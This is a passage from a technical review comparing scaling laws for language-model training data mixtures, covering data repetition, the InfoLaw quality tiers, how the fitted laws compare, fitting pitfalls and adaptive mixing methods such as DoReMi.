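Ordinary trials can also work if the developer runs them at two lengths and extrapolates the best number of passes. By our calculation, the published predictions lie on a straight line through the two points on logarithmic axes. For the three largest models, the average error was about 9 percentage points, compared with 10 for a single matched trial. But testing each mixture at two lengths uses 19% of the full run's tokens, while one matched trial uses 6%.

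An even simpler correction may be to run one ordinary trial and carry over its best number of passes instead of its best share. We calculate that this would give an average error of about 13 points for the same three models. However, the shortest trial can't make more than two passes over the data at any share, so this method would fail whenever the full run needs many more.

### What the remaining error costs

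An error of 10 percentage points can matter when the best share is only 15%. In the full WikiText run with the largest model, the loss was 3.110 at a 15% share and 3.191 at 10%. The matched trial gave 5%, even further from the best share. On PubMed, the loss was 2.714 at the best share of 20% and 2.868 at 10%, and the matched trial again gave 5%. If the loss keeps rising as the share falls below 10%, following the matched trials would raise it by at least 0.08 on WikiText and 0.15 on PubMed. Following the ordinary trials would raise it much more, since a 40% share of WikiText already raised the loss by 0.50.

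In all ten comparisons, choosing the mixture from the shortest matched trial gave too little of the scarce source. The penalty in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, which in its simplest version is P(r − 1)N/U, suggests a reason. Cutting U to a sixteenth while keeping r and N fixed makes the penalty 16 times as large, so the trial overfits more than the full run. The standard law's term for too little data grows less than threefold with the β of Besiroglu and colleagues, so matching r is only a partial correction. Shrinking the model along with the dataset would also keep N/U constant, but *Repetition Mismatch* always used the same model size for the trial and the full run.

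The measured losses don't change smoothly with sampling share. In the full WikiText runs, the loss at a 25% share was 0.12 higher than at 30% and 0.19 higher than at 20%. PubMed had a similar bump at the same share. In the shorter runs that *Repetition Mismatch* repeated with different random seeds, the loss changed by at most 0.0085, so seed variation probably doesn't explain the bumps. Most results come from single runs, and the largest models used only one learning rate at each length.

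With WikiText and PubMed in the same mixture, relying on a single matched trial for the 757-million-parameter model led to using 7.5% of each dataset instead of 17.5%, which raised the loss by 0.08. That model needed trials at two lengths. The 124-million-parameter model needed four lengths to come within about 0.001 of the lowest loss. For each mixture tested, trials at those four lengths together use 94% as many tokens as the full run, which leaves almost no saving.

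By our calculation, testing ten mixtures takes 62% as many tokens as the full run, even with the shortest trials, which are a sixteenth of its length.

### InfoLaw: quality, repetition and model size together

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, combine repetition with data quality. They rank web pages by quality and divide them into six tiers, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. Their law adds up the "information" a model gains from each tier j:

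I = sum over j of q_j V_j log(D) [1 − e^(−λr_j/log(D))]

L = 3.74 I^(−0.044)

V_j is the number of distinct tokens used from the tier, and r_j is the number of passes over them. The quality weight q_j falls by about 60% from each tier to the next. In the bracketed term, each extra pass counts for less than the last. The coefficient λ rises with the logarithm of the compute a model uses per token, so larger models learn more from the first passes and gain less from later ones.

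In InfoLaw, L is a single loss derived from five benchmarks, not a separate loss for each tier. Information never falls as training continues, so with fixed shares InfoLaw always predicts that longer training helps, as the law of Sedova and colleagues does. It can still predict that too high a share of the top tier raises the loss, because repeating good pages may add less information than training on new ones of lower quality.

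Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs covering three mixtures and models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used it to predict the losses of other mixtures and of models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. An ordinary power law in compute, fitted to the same range of model sizes, underestimated the losses of the larger models. With the same coefficients, InfoLaw's predictions also closely matched the losses of runs in which the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained for six times as long.

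Extrapolating to larger models is easier than it looks, because the smaller models had already been trained with the same amounts of repetition. Liu and colleagues scaled the source data in proportion to each training budget, which has the same effect as matching r. A mixture with 80% of its tokens from the top tier therefore makes 16 passes over that tier at every model size.

Choosing between mixtures is harder. On 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was only 0.76. The exponent is so small that, by our calculation, a 0.15% error in the loss corresponds to about 3.5% more or less information.

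The recommended mixtures make more passes over the top-tier text as the training budget grows, and fewer as the model grows. Sedova and colleagues found the same pattern in the best number of passes. With 500 billion tokens of source text, the law gives a 7-billion-parameter model 55% top-tier text for a run of 300 billion tokens and 40% for a run of 1 trillion. We calculate that this amounts to 7 passes over the top-tier text in the shorter run and 16 in the longer one. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the figures are 9 and 20. Liu and colleagues trained a model on a recommended mixture at only one size, 2.5 billion parameters. That mixture gave a lower loss than the preset mixtures they compared it with.

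## What the laws share and where they differ

All the mixture laws are smooth formulas whose coefficients come from finished training runs. They differ mainly in what they leave out. The table compares them, and we counted the coefficients ourselves. For CAMEL, H is the number of hidden domains.

| Law | Inputs | Do other tasks' shares matter? | Does repetition matter? | Coefficients for K tasks | Predictions tested outside the fit |
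|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | p, N | no | no | 6K | three tasks, from fits to two |
| Double Power Law | p, U | no | through U only | 6 + K | new languages and task counts, with M refitted |
| Exponential law | p | yes | no | K² + 2K | new mixtures; larger N and D in separate stages |
| BiMix | p, D | no | no | 5K | new mixtures; slightly longer training |
| Additive law | p, D, N | yes | no | 2K² + 5K | new mixtures; larger models |
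| Joint law | p, D, N | yes | no | 4K² + 5K | larger models |
| CAMEL | p, N | yes | no | 1 + 3H + K(H − 1) per loss | larger models |
| Dai and Zheng | p, D, N | yes | no | 5K | new mixtures; choice of mixture at larger N and D |
| Language-family law | p, D, N | no | no | 6K | smaller shares, more families, other model sizes |
| *ATLAS* | p, U, D, N | yes | yes | 10K | new mixtures, larger N and D, new language counts |
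| *ATLAS*, language-count law | K, D, N | equal shares only | no | 7 per fit | none |
| Sedova and colleagues | p, U, D, N | one abundant source | yes | 9 per scarce source | longer training; larger models |
| Train-test gap law | p, D | one general source | through p and D only | 12 per scarce source | a larger share; longer training |

Of the laws that account for several other tasks, only *ATLAS* discounts repeated text. The two laws with a separate term for overfitting, the Double Power Law and the train-test gap law, omit model size. Hardly any study tests a new amount of unique data while holding everything else fixed.

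Tests on larger models rarely go far beyond the fitted range, and longer extrapolations can fail. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, which covers models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, reports that its law predicted poorly for models that were too large.

### Very small shares

As a task's share of the mixture approaches zero, its predicted loss goes to infinity in BiMix, the language-family law, the Double Power Law, and the laws of Fernandes and colleagues and of Dai and Zheng. The predicted loss approaches a fixed value in the exponential law. It stays finite in the additive law, the joint law and ATLAS if any other text in the mixture helps with the task.

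A finite loss is more realistic, as Ye and colleagues argued. Even guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8.

Both laws predict that loss goes to infinity as a task's share approaches zero, and the exponent determines how small the share must be before the prediction becomes unrealistic. In BiMix with an exponent of 0.05, we calculate that the share would have to fall by a factor of about a trillion to quadruple the predicted loss. The Double Power Law becomes unrealistic at much larger shares. Its capacity term is 4.3 at a 1% share and 10.7 at 0.01%.

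The slope near zero matters more to a developer. If a law's predicted loss rises to infinity as a domain's data approaches zero, the first few tokens from that domain reduce the predicted loss sharply, so the best mixture under that law always includes every domain whose own loss counts toward the objective. The exponential law has a finite slope at zero, so its best mixture can leave a domain out.

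### Very large datasets

Most of the laws omit U and so implicitly assume an unlimited supply of text. In *ATLAS*, U matters only when the dataset is small enough that training repeats it.

Sedova and colleagues' formula lacks this property because they intended it for sources that training covers at least once. With r₁ = 15, we calculate that it gives a negative amount of effective data below about 3% of a pass. A developer applying it to a growing dataset would need to count tokens normally until the first pass ends. The Double Power Law's overfitting term becomes negative for large datasets.

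### More tasks

If a developer doubles the number of tasks, samples them equally and keeps the tokens per task the same, the rule f(p) = p for translation implies that the model must be twice as large to keep the same loss. Dai and Zheng's theory implies the same if all domains have the same coefficients. Under the language-count law in *ATLAS*, the model needs to be only 1.18 times as large.

The exponential and additive laws can't make predictions here until someone estimates coefficients for the new tasks. Reusing old coefficients can be misleading, as in the earlier example of relabelling half of the web pages as a second domain. In that example, Dai and Zheng's law predicts higher losses on the other domains. The exponential law correctly predicts the same losses as before, because t(p/2) + t(p/2) = tp. The additive law with γ = 0.5 predicts lower losses, because the two halves contribute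 41% more than the whole did.

### The comparison on 64 models

Dai and Zheng made the broadest direct comparison of the laws, using the 1-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues trained on 64 random mixtures of 17 Pile domains. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict every domain's loss for the rest.

| Law | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error | Coefficients at this scale |
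|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, full law | 1.53% | 0.034 | 85 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity term only | 2.06% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Additive | 2.21% | 0.052 | 595 |
| BiMix | 2.96% | 0.144 | 34 |
| RegMix | 6.48% | 0.136 | not comparable |
| Exponential | 6.99% | 0.059 | 323 |

The full law has the lowest relative and absolute error, but the ranking of the other laws depends on the measure. BiMix is fourth on relative error and last on absolute error, and the exponential law is the reverse.

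This happens because an absolute error of 0.05 is 2% of a loss of 2.5 but 10% of a loss of 0.5. Dividing a law's mean absolute error by its mean relative error gives the average loss at which it made its errors, with larger percentage errors counting for more. We calculate this average to be about 4.9 for BiMix and 0.8 for the exponential law. BiMix's errors therefore occur mainly where losses are high, which may be in domains with tiny shares, where its power law is least reliable. Relative error is more useful to a developer who cares about code, which usually has a low loss.

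The comparison tests new mixtures at one model size and one training budget, so it doesn't show how well the laws extrapolate to larger models or longer runs. Dai and Zheng also ran the comparison themselves, and some of their choices may have favoured their law.

They fitted BiMix and the exponential law with a standard least-squares routine, started from several random points. For the additive law and their own, they used basin hopping, a more thorough search that jumps between local minima and refines each one. Some of the difference in error between the laws may therefore come from the fitting method.

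RegMix was at a disadvantage because it was fitted to results from fewer than 64 models, compared with 512 in the original study. Liu and colleagues had found that 512 small models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each were more useful than 128 trained on 0.8 billion.

Some of the laws, including Dai and Zheng's own full law, would divide by zero when a task's share is zero. Dai and Zheng left zero shares out when fitting these laws. If they also left them out of the held-out data, these laws had an easier test than the others.

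Dai and Zheng also trained models on mixtures chosen using the laws. The mixture from their full law gave the best result in all four experiments, which used four, seven or 17 domains. This result is more useful to a developer than a low prediction error, although Dai and Zheng were again testing their own law.

### Starting points and measures of error

*(Mis)Fitting* found that only 28 of the 51 papers it reviewed describe how they fitted their curves, and that most don't meaningfully validate their laws. Kudugunta (2026), in *Fixing the Foundation*, a dissertation that includes that review and *ATLAS*, notes that most of the reviewed papers assume a fixed data distribution. Mixture laws usually have more coefficients, so these problems are likely to be worse for them.

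The coefficients fitted to a scaling law can depend on where the search for them starts. *(Mis)Fitting* refitted the standard law to the reconstructed runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. A search that started from their published coefficients barely moved from them, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a closer fit.

Even a search from many starting points may not find the best-fitting coefficients. Mlodozeniec and Frei tested the usual method, with 3,125 starting points, on four sets of real training runs. Its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Other coefficients fitted at least as well, but their forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 at 300 times the largest training compute.

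Basin hopping searches more efficiently, but it also can't show how close its result is to the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei's method can, but in the worst case the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. They tested it on laws with at most five coefficients, whereas Dai and Zheng must fit 85 together for the Pile.

The choice of error measure also affects the fitted law. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly above a threshold, which determines how much it limits the influence of outliers. Hoffmann and colleagues set the threshold at an error of about 0.1%, while *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) sets it at about 5%, so a 1% error counts as an outlier only in the first fit. In *(Mis)Fitting*'s refits, changing the error measure altered the law less than many other choices did, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely.

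### Coefficients that trade off

Different coefficients can produce nearly the same curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the irreducible loss can distort the exponents. If the estimated irreducible loss is too high, a curve with a larger exponent can fit the same points, and the two curves diverge only at larger scales.

The units can make the problem worse. In the term A/N^α, raising α by 0.01 requires multiplying A by 1.23 to keep the same value at 1 billion parameters, so the search has to change both together. *Practical Scaling Laws* divides each variable by its geometric mean before fitting, which makes the search more stable but adds no information to the data.

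In some mixture laws, changes in some coefficients can exactly offset a change in another, as with the redundant coefficient in the exponential law. Researchers should therefore compare the predictions of different fits before comparing their individual coefficients.

### Which runs enter the fit

*(Mis)Fitting* found that removing the largest models from a fit substantially changed the recommended balance between data and model size. Including losses from the middle of training sometimes made fits more stable. Including these losses also gives more weight to runs with more measurements, even though measurements from the same run aren't independent. Weighting can also change how laws compare, as it did in Sedova and colleagues' tests on German.

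Random variation between runs adds further uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei studied runs that used a single random seed each, and they point out that different seeds could change both the fitted law and the range of plausible alternatives. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues repeated their runs with five seeds for mixtures of two or three domains and three seeds for mixtures of seven, so their high average R-squared for the exponential law is less likely to be due to chance.

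### When a good formula gives a bad mixture

Chen, Hu and colleagues also studied methods that adjust the mixture during training. They showed that three of these methods, DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It, implicitly use a linear law for the next stretch of training:

new loss on task i = current loss − (A_i1 p₁ + A_i2 p₂ + … + A_iK p_K)

A_ij measures how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. When Chen, Hu and colleagues fitted these coefficients to measured losses, the linear law worked well, with an average R-squared of 0.947. The three methods each use their own rule to set the coefficients, and the resulting values often differed from the fitted ones. A method tended to perform worse the further its coefficients were from the fitted values. On a mixture of CommonCrawl, GitHub and Wikipedia, DoReMi gave an average perplexity 6.9 points higher than sampling the three equally.

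DoReMi assumes that training on a domain affects only that domain's loss. In one experiment, the fitted coefficients gave a total benefit of 0.274 for ArXiv and 0.282 for StackExchange, which meant that StackExchange should get the larger share. When the researchers refitted the law without effects between domains, the benefits became 0.284 and 0.238, which meant that ArXiv should get the larger share instead. Ignoring a small effect between domains can therefore reverse a recommendation when two domains are nearly equal in value.

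The best coefficients also changed during training. With GitHub and C4, GitHub's benefit was larger after 2,000 steps (0.135 against 0.098), but the two were almost equal after 4,000 steps (0.016 and 0.017). A fixed mixture law can describe only the combined result of these changes.

A law that fits poorly can still lead to a good mixture. When Chen, Hu and colleagues mixed Books with C4, the loss on Books began to rise once the share of Books was large enough. The exponential law couldn't reproduce this rise, and its R-squared was only 0.558. Yet for one random seed, the best share of Books under the fitted law was 17.6%, close to the best tested share of 20%, because the rise occurred at mixtures where the average loss was already high.

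### Whether a term measures the cause in its name

*From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that a fitted power law summarises results within some range and does not by itself identify their cause. For example, in the comparison on 64 models, Dai and Zheng's capacity-only law and the additive law have almost identical errors (2.06% and 2.21%) but explain the effect of the mixture differently. The first assumes that specialised skills compete for limited capacity, while the mixture term in the second describes how useful each domain is, with no reference to capacity. Both can fit because the domains' shares sum to 1, so adding text from a competing domain also means removing text from a helpful one.

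As in the exponential law, the share p causes a similar ambiguity. At a fixed model size and training budget, terms proportional to (pN)^(−α) and (pD)^(−α) vary with p in exactly the same way. Chen, Ma and colleagues fitted the "capacity" term of the Double Power Law at one model size and one budget, so it could partly reflect too little training. Fernandes and colleagues have better evidence that their term reflects capacity, because they varied model size and used plentiful data.

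Foroutan and colleagues tested competition between languages more directly by adding English text without removing any text in the other languages. Performance on the other languages didn't get worse, so the harm in the fixed-budget experiment probably came largely from those languages having fewer tokens.

Training loss is the most useful extra measurement for studying overfitting. The train-test gap law uses it, so its gap term has a clear meaning. The Double Power Law infers overfitting from test losses alone. Chen, Ma and colleagues varied the amount of unique data, which shows that the rise in test loss depends on data scarcity, but the fitted overfitting term can also reflect errors in the capacity term.

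The penalty gp in Sedova and colleagues' law can't measure only overfitting, because it would remain even with unlimited text.

Test loss can also rise for reasons other than overfitting. By our calculation, each run in the Books and C4 experiment processed only about 82 million tokens, so heavy repetition is an unlikely explanation. C4 may instead have taught the model something useful about books. An overfitting term could match that curve closely, but if a developer collected more books in response, the loss might still rise at the same share.
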